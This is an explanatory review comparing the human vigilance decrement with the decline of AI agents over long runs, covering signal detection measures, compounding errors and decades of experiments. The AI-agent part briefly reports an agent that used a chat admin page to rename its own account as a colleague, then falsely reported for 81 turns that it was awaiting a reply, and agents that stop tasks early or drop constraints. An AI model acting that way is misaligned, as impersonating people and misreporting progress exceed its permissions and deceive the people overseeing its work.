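# Vigilance decrement in people and declining performance in AI agents over long runs

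## What is being compared: human monitoring and long agent runs

The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals as a monitoring task goes on. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, first in radar operators and later in drivers, security screeners and others who spend most of their working time waiting for something to happen. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a job through a long series of actions, often do worse work as a run gets longer. Some researchers call this fatigue, a term that may only describe the decline or may also imply a cause.

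### A radar watch and a coding job

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, trace vigilance research to 1943, when the Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why operators of British airborne radars were missing German submarines. The operators had to watch a line sweep round a screen for an echo that might never appear. In Mackworth's laboratory version of the task, detections dropped steeply within the first half hour of a two-hour session. Gawron (2019) reports in *The Watching* that the wartime decline was largest when signals were brief, faint and improbable.

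In a vigilance task, a person monitors a display or a stream of sounds for a long period and responds when a rare signal occurs. Time on task is how long the person has been monitoring without a break. Researchers like these tasks because they can keep the signals identical throughout a session, so if observers miss more signals near the end, it is because the observers have changed.

A coding job is much less repetitive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets AI agents 77 tasks. One is to change how DuckDB, a database program, plans its queries, so that a standard set of test queries runs faster and still returns the right answers. The agent reads source files, edits them, runs a test, reads the result and tries something else, for up to three hours. Across all the tasks and 15 recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, runs averaged about 262 model calls.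 *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a coding agent that kept working for more than ten hours and made over a thousand tool calls.

Late in a long run, AI agents can behave in ways that would look like fatigue in a person. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, includes a close reading of 50 failed runs, most of them by Codex and Claude Code. The agents often hit an error, made a superficial fix, ran the same command, got the same error, and repeated this until they ran out of steps. In long runs, they also dropped constraints from earlier in the job.

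Scores do not always fall over long runs. Li and colleagues scored each run every 30 minutes on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mean rose from 0.29 at the first check to 0.43 at the end. Only 65 runs finished more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a late move can ruin earlier work. But the score measures cumulative progress, so a rising score does not rule out that individual steps became less accurate over time.

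Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. Software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools and passes the results back. A step is one pass through the loop; *Failure as a Process* (2026) defines it as one turn with one piece of reasoning and one action. The trajectory is the full sequence of steps and results in a run. The context is the text the model reads before it produces its next output, including whatever record of the run the harness has kept. Li and colleagues estimate that the third hour of their runs accounted for 51% of the total cost, because this record grew and every step sent the model a longer history. Their estimate ignores the discounts that providers give for repeated text.

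*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) follows one agent run from beginning to end. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It opened the company chat's administration page, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns of the 98-action run, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. A graph of useful work against time would fall to zero, but an early mistake explains the whole decline, so we need not assume that the model became less able during the run.

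### Telling lost sensitivity from caution

A radar operator who misses more submarines late in the watch may have become worse at telling an echo from noise, or may see the echoes as well as ever but want more certainty before raising the alarm. The number of missed signals alone does not show which has changed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, measures each separately.

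Every event in a vigilance task is either a signal or a non-signal, and the observer either responds or stays silent. A response to a signal is a hit, and silence is a miss. A response to a non-signal is a false alarm, and silence is a correct rejection. Signal detection theory assumes that each event produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind and that the amount varies by chance. On a graph, the evidence from non-signals forms one bell curve, and the evidence from signals forms an overlapping bell curve further to the right.

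Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The observer responds when the evidence passes a cut-off, and the criterion, c, is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. At c = 0 the observer leans towards neither answer; a higher c means more caution. Both numbers come from the hit rate (the share of signals that draw a response) and the false-alarm rate (the share of non-signals that do):

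d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the centre of a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose an observer starts a watch with 85% hits and 5% false alarms. The z-values are 1.036 and −1.645, which gives d′ = 2.68 and c = 0.30. Later in the watch, hits have fallen to 70% and false alarms to 2%, so the z-values are 0.524 and −2.054, which gives d′ = 2.58 and c = 0.76. The observer now catches 15 fewer signals in every hundred. The change in criterion alone would have lowered hits to about 72%, while the change in sensitivity alone would have lowered them only to about 84%, so nearly all of the loss comes from the observer becoming more cautious about reporting signals.

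The same fall in hits can have other explanations, and false alarms help to tell them apart. If sensitivity alone had dropped, false alarms would have gone up. In their history of the field in *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) stress that the observer may also not be attending at all for part of the watch. During such a lapse there are no hits and no false alarms, so the formulas give both lower sensitivity and greater caution, even though neither has changed while the observer is attending.

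| Point in the watch | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, mostly more caution | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Later, less sensitivity and the same criterion | 70% | 13% | 1.65 | 0.30 |
| Later, no attention to about 18% of events | 70% | 4.1% | 2.26 | 0.61 |

Greater caution is not necessarily a fault. Under Gawron's rule, the best cut-off depends on how many non-signals there are for each signal and on the stakes of each outcome. With fifty non-signals to every signal and equal stakes, an ideal observer responds only to evidence that is at least fifty times likelier to come from a signal than from a non-signal. The observer in the example requires a ratio of about two to one at the start of the watch and seven to one later, and so moves closer to the ideal while missing more signals. On a submarine patrol the stakes are unequal,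 since a miss may lead to the loss of a ship, and this lowers the best cut-off.

Reporting these measures to two decimal places also overstates their reliability. They assume bell curves of equal width, which may not hold, and in a quiet watch they depend on very few events. In a stretch with 200 non-signals, a 2% false-alarm rate means four false alarms. Two fewer would raise d′ from 2.58 to 2.85.

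### Compounding

Studies of agents often count finished tasks, and that count falls with task length even if the agent never gets worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens through compounding. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and the agent never repairs an error, a task of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. With p = 0.99, the agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks, although its hundredth step is exactly as reliable as its first. Compounding also means that a small gain in reliability per step lets the agent complete much longer tasks. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the task length at which success falls to one half from 69 steps to 693.

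For people, as for AI agents, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of attempts, even when the error rate stays constant. A radar operator who catches 85% of signals all day has only about a 20% chance of catching ten in a row. This is not a vigilance decrement, because the operator's detection rate has not fallen.

If a second agent's per-step accuracy falls evenly from 0.99 at the first step to 0.97 at the hundredth, its chance of an error triples over the run, and it completes about 13% of its tasks. Only this second agent resembles the radar operator. But an agent with a constant accuracy of 0.98 also completes about 13% of 100-step tasks, so the success rate at that length does not distinguish a steady agent from a deteriorating one.

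Measuring per-step accuracy at different points in the run can tell them apart. Sinha and colleagues score each update as right or wrong regardless of whether the agent's state was already wrong, so one early mistake doesn't count against every later step. They and Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that accuracy fell as runs went on, both using models from 2025 or earlier.

Decline is harder to measure outside such controlled tasks, because a coding agent's late steps are different work from its early ones. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), the odds that an agent followed a given instruction fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function it wrote. Compliance seemed to recover late in the session, but largely because the agent had moved on to kinds of files in which it complied more often anyway. A vigilance experiment avoids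 this problem by repeating the same signal. Real agents also recover from some of their errors, so errors can't be assumed to be permanent. For this reason, *Failure as a Process* uses "error" only for a problem at one step and "failure" for the outcome of the run.

### What "agents get tired" could mean

The sentence can make three claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest comparison is that the curves look alike: an agent's accuracy falls over a run as a person's detection rate falls over a watch. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, use the word fatigue roughly in this way, for a progressive decline within a single run. They track the decline through three signals inside the model, including how much weight it still gives to its original instructions. They tested nine models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, small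 by current standards, and they state that the requirements behind their fatigue index are not a theory of why the decline happens. A similar curve can show an operator when to expect trouble, but it gives little guidance on what to do about it, because similar curves can have different causes that need different remedies, as with a battery running down and a knife losing its edge.

A stronger claim is that the same conditions make both declines better or worse. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decrement in his observers. If agents tire in this sense, a pause should help them too. A test could compare an agent left idle for an hour, with its context unchanged, with one that continues immediately from a short summary of its work. Improvement in the idle agent would be a striking parallel with people. If only the agent with the summary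 improved, that would suggest the decline came from the text in its context. Even if the same remedy helped both people and agents, the causes could differ, because a break could help a person through rest or a change of scene, and a fresh context could help an agent by being shorter or by leaving out its old mistakes.

The strongest claim is that both declines have the same kind of cause. For people, the main candidates are resource depletion, in which sustained attention uses up a limited capacity that only rest restores, and effort withdrawal, in which the capacity remains but the person gives less of it to the task. For agents, researchers have proposed a context-length effect, in which accuracy falls simply because the context contains more text, and self-conditioning, in which an agent tends to make more errors after reading its own earlier ones.

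Engineers' language tends to blur the two kinds of decline together. Anthropic's guide to context engineering compares models to humans who "lose focus" and describes an "attention budget" that every new token (a word or piece of a word) depletes. The guide attributes the strain on this budget to the length of the text rather than to hours of work, so although the wording suggests resource depletion, a model given the same long text at its first step would face the same strain. A rested radar operator, by contrast, is in a different state from one who has been watching for two hours.

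Other agent behaviour looks more like withdrawn effort. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, would wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, which engineers nicknamed "context anxiety". Determining whether the nickname describes something people and models share would require evidence about causes, not just similar behaviour.

If the decline in people and the decline in agents had the same cause, we would expect the same remedies to help both, and the two would probably follow similar curves. But similar curves or shared remedies would not establish a shared cause. Three questions therefore remain open: whether agents get less accurate on steps of equal difficulty, whether anything like rest restores them, and whether the change in an agent during a run is the same kind of thing as the change in a person during a watch.

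## The Mackworth clock and the course of the human decline

The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long an airborne radar operator could usefully stay at the screen. The operators who missed submarines over the Bay of Biscay were extensively trained and obviously motivated to do well, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on tank crews and similar teams. Mackworth's laboratory version reproduced the monotony of the watch but little else.

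### The clock test

Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the apparatus as a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface. The pointer moved the same distance every second, but occasionally it made a double jump, which the observer had to report. It made 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements. On a two-hour watch, an observer had to judge about 7,200 movements.

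*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection accuracy was down by about 10 percent after the first half hour and declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. With only 12 signals to catch, each miss lowers an observer's score by about eight percentage points, so a ten-point decline is little more than one extra miss. Such a small change shows clearly only in an average over many observers.

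Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories that all used about 30 signals an hour. Detections fell in all three, but by different amounts. In one they fell from about 85% to about 75%, and in the other two from roughly 67% and 72% to just above 50%.

Mackworth also had some observers do two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them, and their performance recovered fully after the break. Others watched for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their detections then rose sharply, although having to wait for the telephone lowered their performance overall.

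Another group had a second display board showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned these observers to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals. The warning made no difference. However, Klein and Feltmate report that telling observers how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decrement.

Reviews of this work can seem to disagree about whether encouragement helps because they describe different interventions. Klein and Feltmate write that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect, which fits the danger-zone warning. Shalev describes a sharp improvement after the telephone message. That message also interrupted the task, which is why Klein and Feltmate group it with the half-hour break. A call about something unrelated to the task would have helped to separate the effects of encouragement and interruption.

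### How fast detections fall

Reviewers differ slightly on when Mackworth's drop occurs. Hemmerich and colleagues put it within the first 30 minutes, and Shalev puts it after that. An experimenter who scores detections in half-hour blocks cannot tell which is right, because averaging over a block hides any change within it. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, complained that researchers often used blocks of 10 to 30 minutes even though most of the decline happens in the first 30 minutes.

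Teichner tried to find a single time course in 37 studies of people watching for a simple visual signal. When he plotted all the detection rates against time, he saw almost no relationship. He blamed this mainly on how few researchers had properly measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began. He therefore used the highest score each study reported in the first half hour as its starting level, grouped the studies by that level and drew curves through the points by eye.

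Observers lost about 10 percentage points on average. Half of the loss came within 15 minutes and almost all of it within 35, and the decline was complete by 60. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, citing Teichner's 1974 review, puts the end of the decline at 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Teichner called the data weak, and his estimates of the starting levels could be too high or too low. The highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so later scores will tend to be lower even if the observer has not changed. But a study that reported its first score late may have missed the steepest part of the fall. The 10-point figure also averages very different results, with about as many studies finding smaller losses as larger ones.

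The clock may exaggerate the decline. The studies with unusually large and lasting losses made the eyes work hard, for example by following a moving pointer, and Teichner suspected that tired eyes were adding to the loss of vigilance. He left studies that used clocks with a continuously sweeping hand out of his main curves because they usually showed far greater losses than any others. Radar work had prompted the research, but he found only two acceptable sets of data from simulated radar, and neither showed a decline.

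Researchers often describe the average decline with an exponential curve, in which each equal stretch of time removes the same share of the loss still to come. One way to write it is:

D(t) = D_end + (D_start − D_end) × 2^(−t/h)

Here D(t) is the detection rate after t minutes, and h is the time it takes for half of the loss to occur. If the rate starts at 85% and settles at 75%, with h at 15 minutes, it is 80% after 15 minutes, 77% after 35 and just under 76% after an hour, which is close to Teichner's average.

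Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individual observers rarely follow such a curve. Averaging may partly explain the difference. Suppose each observer drops suddenly from 85% to 75%, and everyone who has not yet dropped has the same, constant chance of doing so each minute. The group's average will then follow an exponential curve, even though nobody declined gradually.

Some people even improve. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, between one third and two thirds of participants did better in the third block of a vigilance task than in the first, while the group average fell. Some of that improvement is probably noise. Individuals do not always differ so much, and in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, the design of the task mattered far more than who was doing it. On one version of its simulated network-security task, 24 of 25 participants declined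 along with the group, and on another, 24 of 25 improved.

### What makes the decline steeper

The cause of the decrement is still one of the field's central open questions, according to *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026). Researchers know more about which tasks make the decrement worse.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* gives most weight to the event rate, the number of signals and non-signals an observer must judge each minute. When events come faster, people detect fewer signals, respond more slowly and tend to decline more. Several researchers found that a faster rate lowered performance even when they added signals in proportion to the events. They added signals because showing 30 events a minute instead of 5 with the same number of signals makes each event only one sixth as likely to be a signal, which could itself have lowered performance.

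The regularity of events affects performance, as does their rate. When events come at regular intervals, an observer can rest briefly between them. Scerbo and colleagues removed these rests by making the intervals irregular, and performance got worse.

Faint or brief signals also make the decline steeper. Stronger signals raise detections, and in one experiment with pulses of sound, suddenly increasing the volume halfway through raised them for the rest of the session. Longer signals help too, though the gains shrink as signals lengthen and stop at about four seconds. For a clock where the signal was a pause in the sweep of the hand, Teichner's plots show very large losses with the shortest pauses and much smaller ones with pauses of 0.6 or 0.8 seconds.

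People also catch a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, and this effect can last beyond the session. In a later test, observers who had trained with frequent signals did better than those who had trained with rare ones, whether the test signals were frequent or rare.

A 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, described by Klein and Feltmate, suggests that rare signals also make people less willing to respond. Observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36% between conditions. Hit and false alarm rates were both higher when signals were more common. Over the session, observers became somewhat more cautious, particularly when signals were rare, but their sensitivity did not change.

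In some vigilance tasks, the observer must compare each event with a remembered standard, while in others everything needed for the judgement is on the screen. Performance typically declines more steeply when the standard must be remembered, and some researchers have taken this as evidence that memory draws on a limited resource of its own.

Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, looked for a simpler explanation. They had students act as air traffic controllers for 40 minutes. Two coloured letters appeared every two seconds, and 40 of the 1,200 pairs signalled a collision. One group looked for a mismatch between the letters or colours on the screen. The other had to remember a particular combination, a red "p" with a blue "d". A ten-minute pretest set each person's display time so that everyone would start at a similar level.

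The memory group declined more steeply only when the researchers counted responses after a deadline as errors. This suggests that some of the steeper decline in older memory tasks came from people responding more slowly. If a judgement already takes longer, the same slowing late in the session pushes more responses past the deadline. But the experiment had fewer than 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a small difference in accuracy.

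More complicated displays can worsen the decrement or almost remove it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a study in which Jerison had observers watch three displays at once, and their detections declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 possible signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their observers were far from perfect throughout.

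### Tests that last minutes

Researchers can now produce a decline within minutes, for example by making the task harder, so their tests differ from Mackworth's clock in other ways besides length.

| Test | What the person does | Typical signs of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Mackworth clock | Reports a rare double jump | Missed jumps |
| Continuous performance test | Responds to target letters or images in a stream | Missed targets, slower responses |
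| Psychomotor vigilance test | Responds as fast as possible whenever a stimulus appears | Slower and more variable responses, lapses |
| Sustained Attention to Response Task | Responds to frequent stimuli and holds back for a rare one | Responses to the rare stimulus |
| Gradual-onset continuous performance test | Does the same while each image slowly changes into the next | Responses to the rare image, more variable timing |

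The original continuous performance test shows one letter a second. At least 20% of events are signals, and the test commonly lasts 10 minutes, according to *The abbreviated vigilance task and cerebral hemodynamics* (Helton, Hollander and colleagues, 2007). Researchers have used the test to compare healthy people with people who have brain damage or other clinical conditions, and have often ignored whether performance fell during the test.

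Every stimulus in the psychomotor vigilance test calls for a response. Without non-signals, researchers cannot calculate d′ from hits and false alarms as they would for Mackworth's clock. They use response times instead, which *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention* (Lim and Dinges, 2008) describes as extremely sensitive to lost sleep.

Some evidence links slower responses with missed signals. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Jenkins had people respond to flashes of light while watching a pointer for double jumps. Over the session, they responded more slowly to the flashes and missed more of the jumps. They were best at detecting jumps when they were responding fastest to the flashes.

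But response times need not follow the same curve as detection rates, which typically drop early and then level off. In *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering*, response times on the psychomotor vigilance test rose over four blocks. The trend was linear, with no significant sign of a similar early change and later levelling-off.

In the Sustained Attention to Response Task, people press a key for nearly every stimulus, so pressing becomes a habit. Someone who stops paying attention is likely to press when they should hold back, whereas an inattentive person watching Mackworth's clock fails to respond. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people doing a demanding version of the task correctly held back on 59% of the rare trials that required it in the first block and 50% in the fourth, while people doing an easier version stayed at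 about 65% throughout.

The gradual-onset test also has people press a button for most images. Each image fades into the next, so no sudden change on the screen can draw their attention back to the task when it wanders.

Shalev considers it an open question whether declines over minutes and over hours are the same phenomenon. One possibility is that a single process runs faster under heavier demands. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* notes that detection can begin to decline within five minutes on some tasks. Shalev also raises the possibility that the longer decline has its own basis in the brain and appears only when a task is repetitive, boring and prolonged.

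It is hard to tell whether short and long tests measure the same decline, because the tests also differ in other ways. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish executive vigilance, deciding whether an event is a signal, from arousal vigilance, reacting quickly to something that always needs a response. They describe a test that measures both in the same session, and report that caffeine, exercise and brain stimulation affect the two differently. So if a ten-minute reaction test and a two-hour watch give different results, the reason could be the kind of response required rather than the length. A better comparison would use the same task at both lengths, and check whether the people who decline most over ten minutes also decline most over two hours, and whether the same remedies help them at both lengths.

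### A random-climb model

Hod (2026) models the decline mathematically in *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks*. A worker repeats one operation until getting it right N times in a row, and any mistake resets the count to zero, as when a house of cards collapses. Errors compound as they do in an agent's multi-step task, except that the worker can always start again.

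In the model, Hod also assumes that the chance of getting an operation right, s(t), falls as the number of operations, t, grows. This assumption is based on earlier experiments rather than a theory of attention.

The chance of N correct operations in a row is the product of N successive values of s, which Hod writes as Q(t). For workers so tired that they usually fail at any single operation, the share F who have not yet finished changes approximately as follows:

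dF/dt = −Q(t) × F

The unfinished share shrinks quickly when Q is large, and more slowly as workers tire and Q falls. If Q falls fast enough, some workers never finish, however long they continue.

Hod shows that the boundary lies where s falls in proportion to t^(−1/N). At this boundary, the chance of success halves each time the number of operations grows eightfold if N = 3, or about a thousandfold if N = 10. For all workers to finish a long unbroken sequence, accuracy can therefore fall only very slowly. If it falls exponentially towards zero, some workers never finish.

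Hod does not fit the model to data, and the model matches vigilance experiments only loosely. A missed double jump on Mackworth's clock does not cancel the jumps the observer has already caught. Average detection rates also level off well above zero, whereas in Hod's model the only workers who never finish are those whose accuracy keeps falling towards zero. If accuracy levels off above zero, every worker finishes eventually, but even a modest drop can cause a long delay. A worker who is right 85% of the time needs about 27 operations on average to get ten right in a row, while one who is right 75% of the time needs about 67.

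## Whether observers lose sensitivity, grow cautious or stop attending

Observers may miss more signals late in a watch because they become less sensitive to signals, more cautious about reporting them, or more prone to lapses of attention. Psychologists have disagreed about the cause ever since they could first measure sensitivity and caution separately.

### Opposite results in 1963

Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to a 1961 symposium, where the psychologist Donald Broadbent explained signal detection theory to a colleague. Broadbent suspected that observers keep their sensitivity (d′) during a watch but become more reluctant to report signals (a higher criterion, c). In 1963, he and Margaret Gregory published visual and auditory experiments in which the criterion rose and d′ did not fall. But their observers' detections had not fallen either, so there was no decrement for the rising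 criterion to explain.

In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported that d′ did fall. Their observers watched a clock hand sweep round and had to detect brief pauses in its movement. The loss appeared even in a forced-choice version, where observers had to pick which option contained the signal and so could not lower their score by being reluctant to respond.

Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. Observers answered yes or no to every flash and said whether they were sure. Again d′ held steady. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity might fall only when a task demands a lot of the senses. Klein and Feltmate think this unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor found a loss at every level of difficulty they tested, with d′ from 1 to 3, and d′ for the flashes was in the middle of that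 range. However, two tasks with the same d′ can strain the eyes differently. Following a moving hand may tire them more than watching a fixed lamp, as Teichner later suspected.

Jane Mackworth's later experiments narrowed the disagreement by showing that sensitivity (d′) falls only under some conditions. When observers watched for brighter flashes in a series, d′ fell if the flashes came quickly but not if they came slowly. She also compared a sweeping clock with the jumping clock that Norman Mackworth had used, and d′ fell only on the sweeping one, so the jumping clock task that started vigilance research may not reduce sensitivity at all.

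By 1977, John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had reviewed about 30 further studies. Observers consistently became more cautious, and this often explained the whole fall in detections. When d′ did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%.

### Fast events and a remembered standard

Raja Parasuraman sorted the published experiments by type and concluded in 1979 that sensitivity (d′) fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. Swets put the limit for "quickly" at one event every 2.5 seconds. Researchers call tasks that require this comparison successive and the rest simultaneous. Even fast successive tasks did not always reduce sensitivity.

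Parasuraman tested this with four groups of listeners, who heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, the sounds were bursts of noise, and the signals were bursts with a tone hidden in them. In the successive task, the sounds were tones, and the signals were slightly louder tones. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice a minute at the fast rate, so they made up the same share of the sounds at both rates.

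After each sound, listeners chose one of four confidence ratings. Each level of confidence works like a separate criterion, so Parasuraman could estimate d′ from several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates in a single session. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which suggests growing caution. Sensitivity fell only in the group that heard sounds in quick succession and had to remember the usual loudness.

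Parasuraman ran a second experiment with pairs of flashing lights, because a tone hidden in noise differs from a louder tone in more than its demands on memory. In the successive task, both lights dimmed slightly, so the observer had to remember their usual brightness. In one simultaneous task, only one light dimmed, and the observer could compare it with the other. In the other simultaneous task, a small circle appeared inside one of the lights. Hits fell in all three tasks, but d′ fell only when both lights dimmed.

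Klein and Feltmate doubt that memory is the crucial difference. The brain may respond less and less to a repeated sound, and its response to a slightly louder tone could decline too because the tones are so similar. A tone hidden in noise might escape this effect. The experiment with lights weakens their objection, because observers did not become less sensitive to a single dimmed light even though it closely resembles an ordinary one.

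### The 1995 meta-analysis

See and colleagues pooled 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, containing 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by a measure of random variation in the scores. The mean effect was 0.71, which is relative to that variation and does not mean that d′ fell by 0.71.

Klein and Feltmate reproduce the breakdown by task, in which "sensory" signals are physical changes such as a brighter light and "symbolic" signals involve letters or digits.

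| Comparison | Event rate | Signals | Conditions | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Low | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous | Low | Symbolic | 1 | 0.00 |
| Simultaneous | High | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | High | Symbolic | 30 | 0.47 |
| Successive | Low | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Successive | Low | Symbolic | 3 | 0.78 |
| Successive | High | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
| Successive | High | Symbolic | 5 | 0.76 |

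These rows add up to 136 conditions and average about 0.64, so the table probably contains an error. The differences between rows still matter. Fast successive tasks show a sizeable loss, as Parasuraman would have predicted, but so do several kinds of task that he thought would show none. Slow simultaneous tasks have the largest mean, although it is based on only seven conditions. See and colleagues concluded that observers lose sensitivity in many more situations than researchers had believed.

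Event rate still mattered for some tasks. In successive tasks with sensory signals, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. In simultaneous tasks with symbols, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. In successive tasks with symbols and simultaneous tasks with sensory signals, it fell slightly as events came faster.

### When false alarms are near zero

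A meta-analysis inherits any bias in the measures it combines. In 2016, David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that modern vigilance tasks are often so short or easy that observers make almost no false alarms. An observer who grows more cautious should make fewer hits and fewer false alarms. If false alarms are already near zero, only hits can fall noticeably, and the observer appears to have lost sensitivity.

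Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 4.22 while growing caution lowers the hit rate from 95% to 85%. The true false-alarm rate must then fall from 0.5% to about 0.07%. In a block with 50 non-signals, most such observers would make no false alarms at either rate. The formula for d′ cannot use a rate of zero, because z(0) is minus infinity, so researchers substitute a small number, commonly half a false alarm, which gives a rate of 1% in this block.

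| Block | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, true values | 95% | 0.5% | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Late, true values | 85% | 0.07% | 4.22 | 1.07 |
| Early, as scored | 95% | 1% | 3.97 | 0.34 |
| Late, as scored | 85% | 1% | 3.36 | 0.64 |

The scored d′ falls by 0.61 although the observer's sensitivity has not changed. The scored rise in caution is also only half the true rise. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) use this second distortion against Thomson's team in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. They argue that if low false-alarm rates make both measures unreliable, Thomson's team cannot use them to show that caution changed and sensitivity did not.

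Some researchers use another measure of sensitivity, A′, which does not assume bell curves but has a similar weakness. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations by McCarley and colleagues in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction, even though true sensitivity stayed the same.

This artefact seems to occur in real data too. Luna and colleagues gave many people the ANTI-Vea, a test that includes watching for an arrow slightly out of line. A′ fell over the session only among people whose false-alarm rate started close to zero. Some of the losses that See and colleagues pooled may have arisen in the same way, and how many depends on the false-alarm rates in the original studies.

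### The lure experiment

Thomson, Besner and Smilek tested their argument by giving people more chances to make false alarms. Participants watched words appear on their own computers and responded to the names of four-legged animals, such as "llama". In the standard version, all the other words named unrelated things, such as "phone". In the lure version, some of the other words named animals that don't have four legs, such as "lobster".

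Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018) give the full design in *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* A new word appeared every 1.3 seconds, in five blocks of 100 words. Each block had 10 signals, and in the lure version the other 90 words were 10 lures and 80 unrelated words.

When Thomson's team counted false alarms to all the non-signals, sensitivity fell and caution rose in both versions. When they compared only signals with lures, caution still rose but sensitivity showed no decline. False alarms to lures became less common over time, but they should have become more common if people had simply been getting worse at telling llamas from lobsters.

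Fraulini and colleagues object that the lures changed the decision people had to make. With three kinds of word, a participant might use one criterion to separate animals from objects and another to separate four-legged animals from the rest, and a single d′ or c cannot describe both. They also point out that the task was online, took only about 12 minutes and tested knowledge of words, whereas most evidence about sensitivity loss comes from sights and sounds. These are good reasons not to generalise from this task to radar watches.

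Claypoole and colleagues, a group that included all of the critics, then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 130 students. Hits fell over time and the students became more cautious, but their sensitivity rose, whether the researchers counted all false alarms or only those to lures.

Sensitivity can rise while hits fall if false alarms fall enough. For example, if hits go from 85% to 80% while false alarms to lures go from 40% to 25%, d′ rises from 1.29 to 1.52. Practice at sorting the words could produce such a rise. It could also hide a small loss of sensitivity caused by time on task, so a rising average does not prove that there was no such loss.

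### How to detect lapses

In another paper from 1963, Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett proposed that observers decide from moment to moment whether to attend to the display. The resulting lapses lower d′ and raise c, falsely suggesting lost sensitivity and extra caution.

Researchers can separate lapses from the other two changes by using signals of different strengths. For each strength, they plot how often the observer reports a signal. The result is usually an S-shaped graph called a psychometric curve. One version is:

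P(x) = g + (1 − g − λ) / (1 + e^(−s(x − m)))

P(x) is the chance that the observer reports a signal of strength x. The midpoint of the curve, m, shows the criterion, and greater caution moves it to the right. The steepness, s, shows sensitivity. The lapse rate, λ, is how often the observer fails to report even the most obvious signals. The guess rate, g, is how often the observer reports a signal when there is almost no evidence for one.

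The table below uses this formula with no guessing. Each of the three changes lowers reports of a weak signal from 73% to 60%, but they affect the other events differently.

| Observer | Clear non-signal | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 73% | 98% |
| More cautious | 3% | 60% | 97% |
| Less sensitive | 23% | 60% | 84% |
| Lapses on 18% of events | 4% | 60% | 81% |

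A cautious observer still catches nearly all the strong signals, while one who is not paying attention misses both strong and weak ones. Researchers could not distinguish the two in an experiment with only weak signals.

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared psychometric curves for the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults. They found evidence that observers became more cautious, lost sensitivity and had more lapses of attention.

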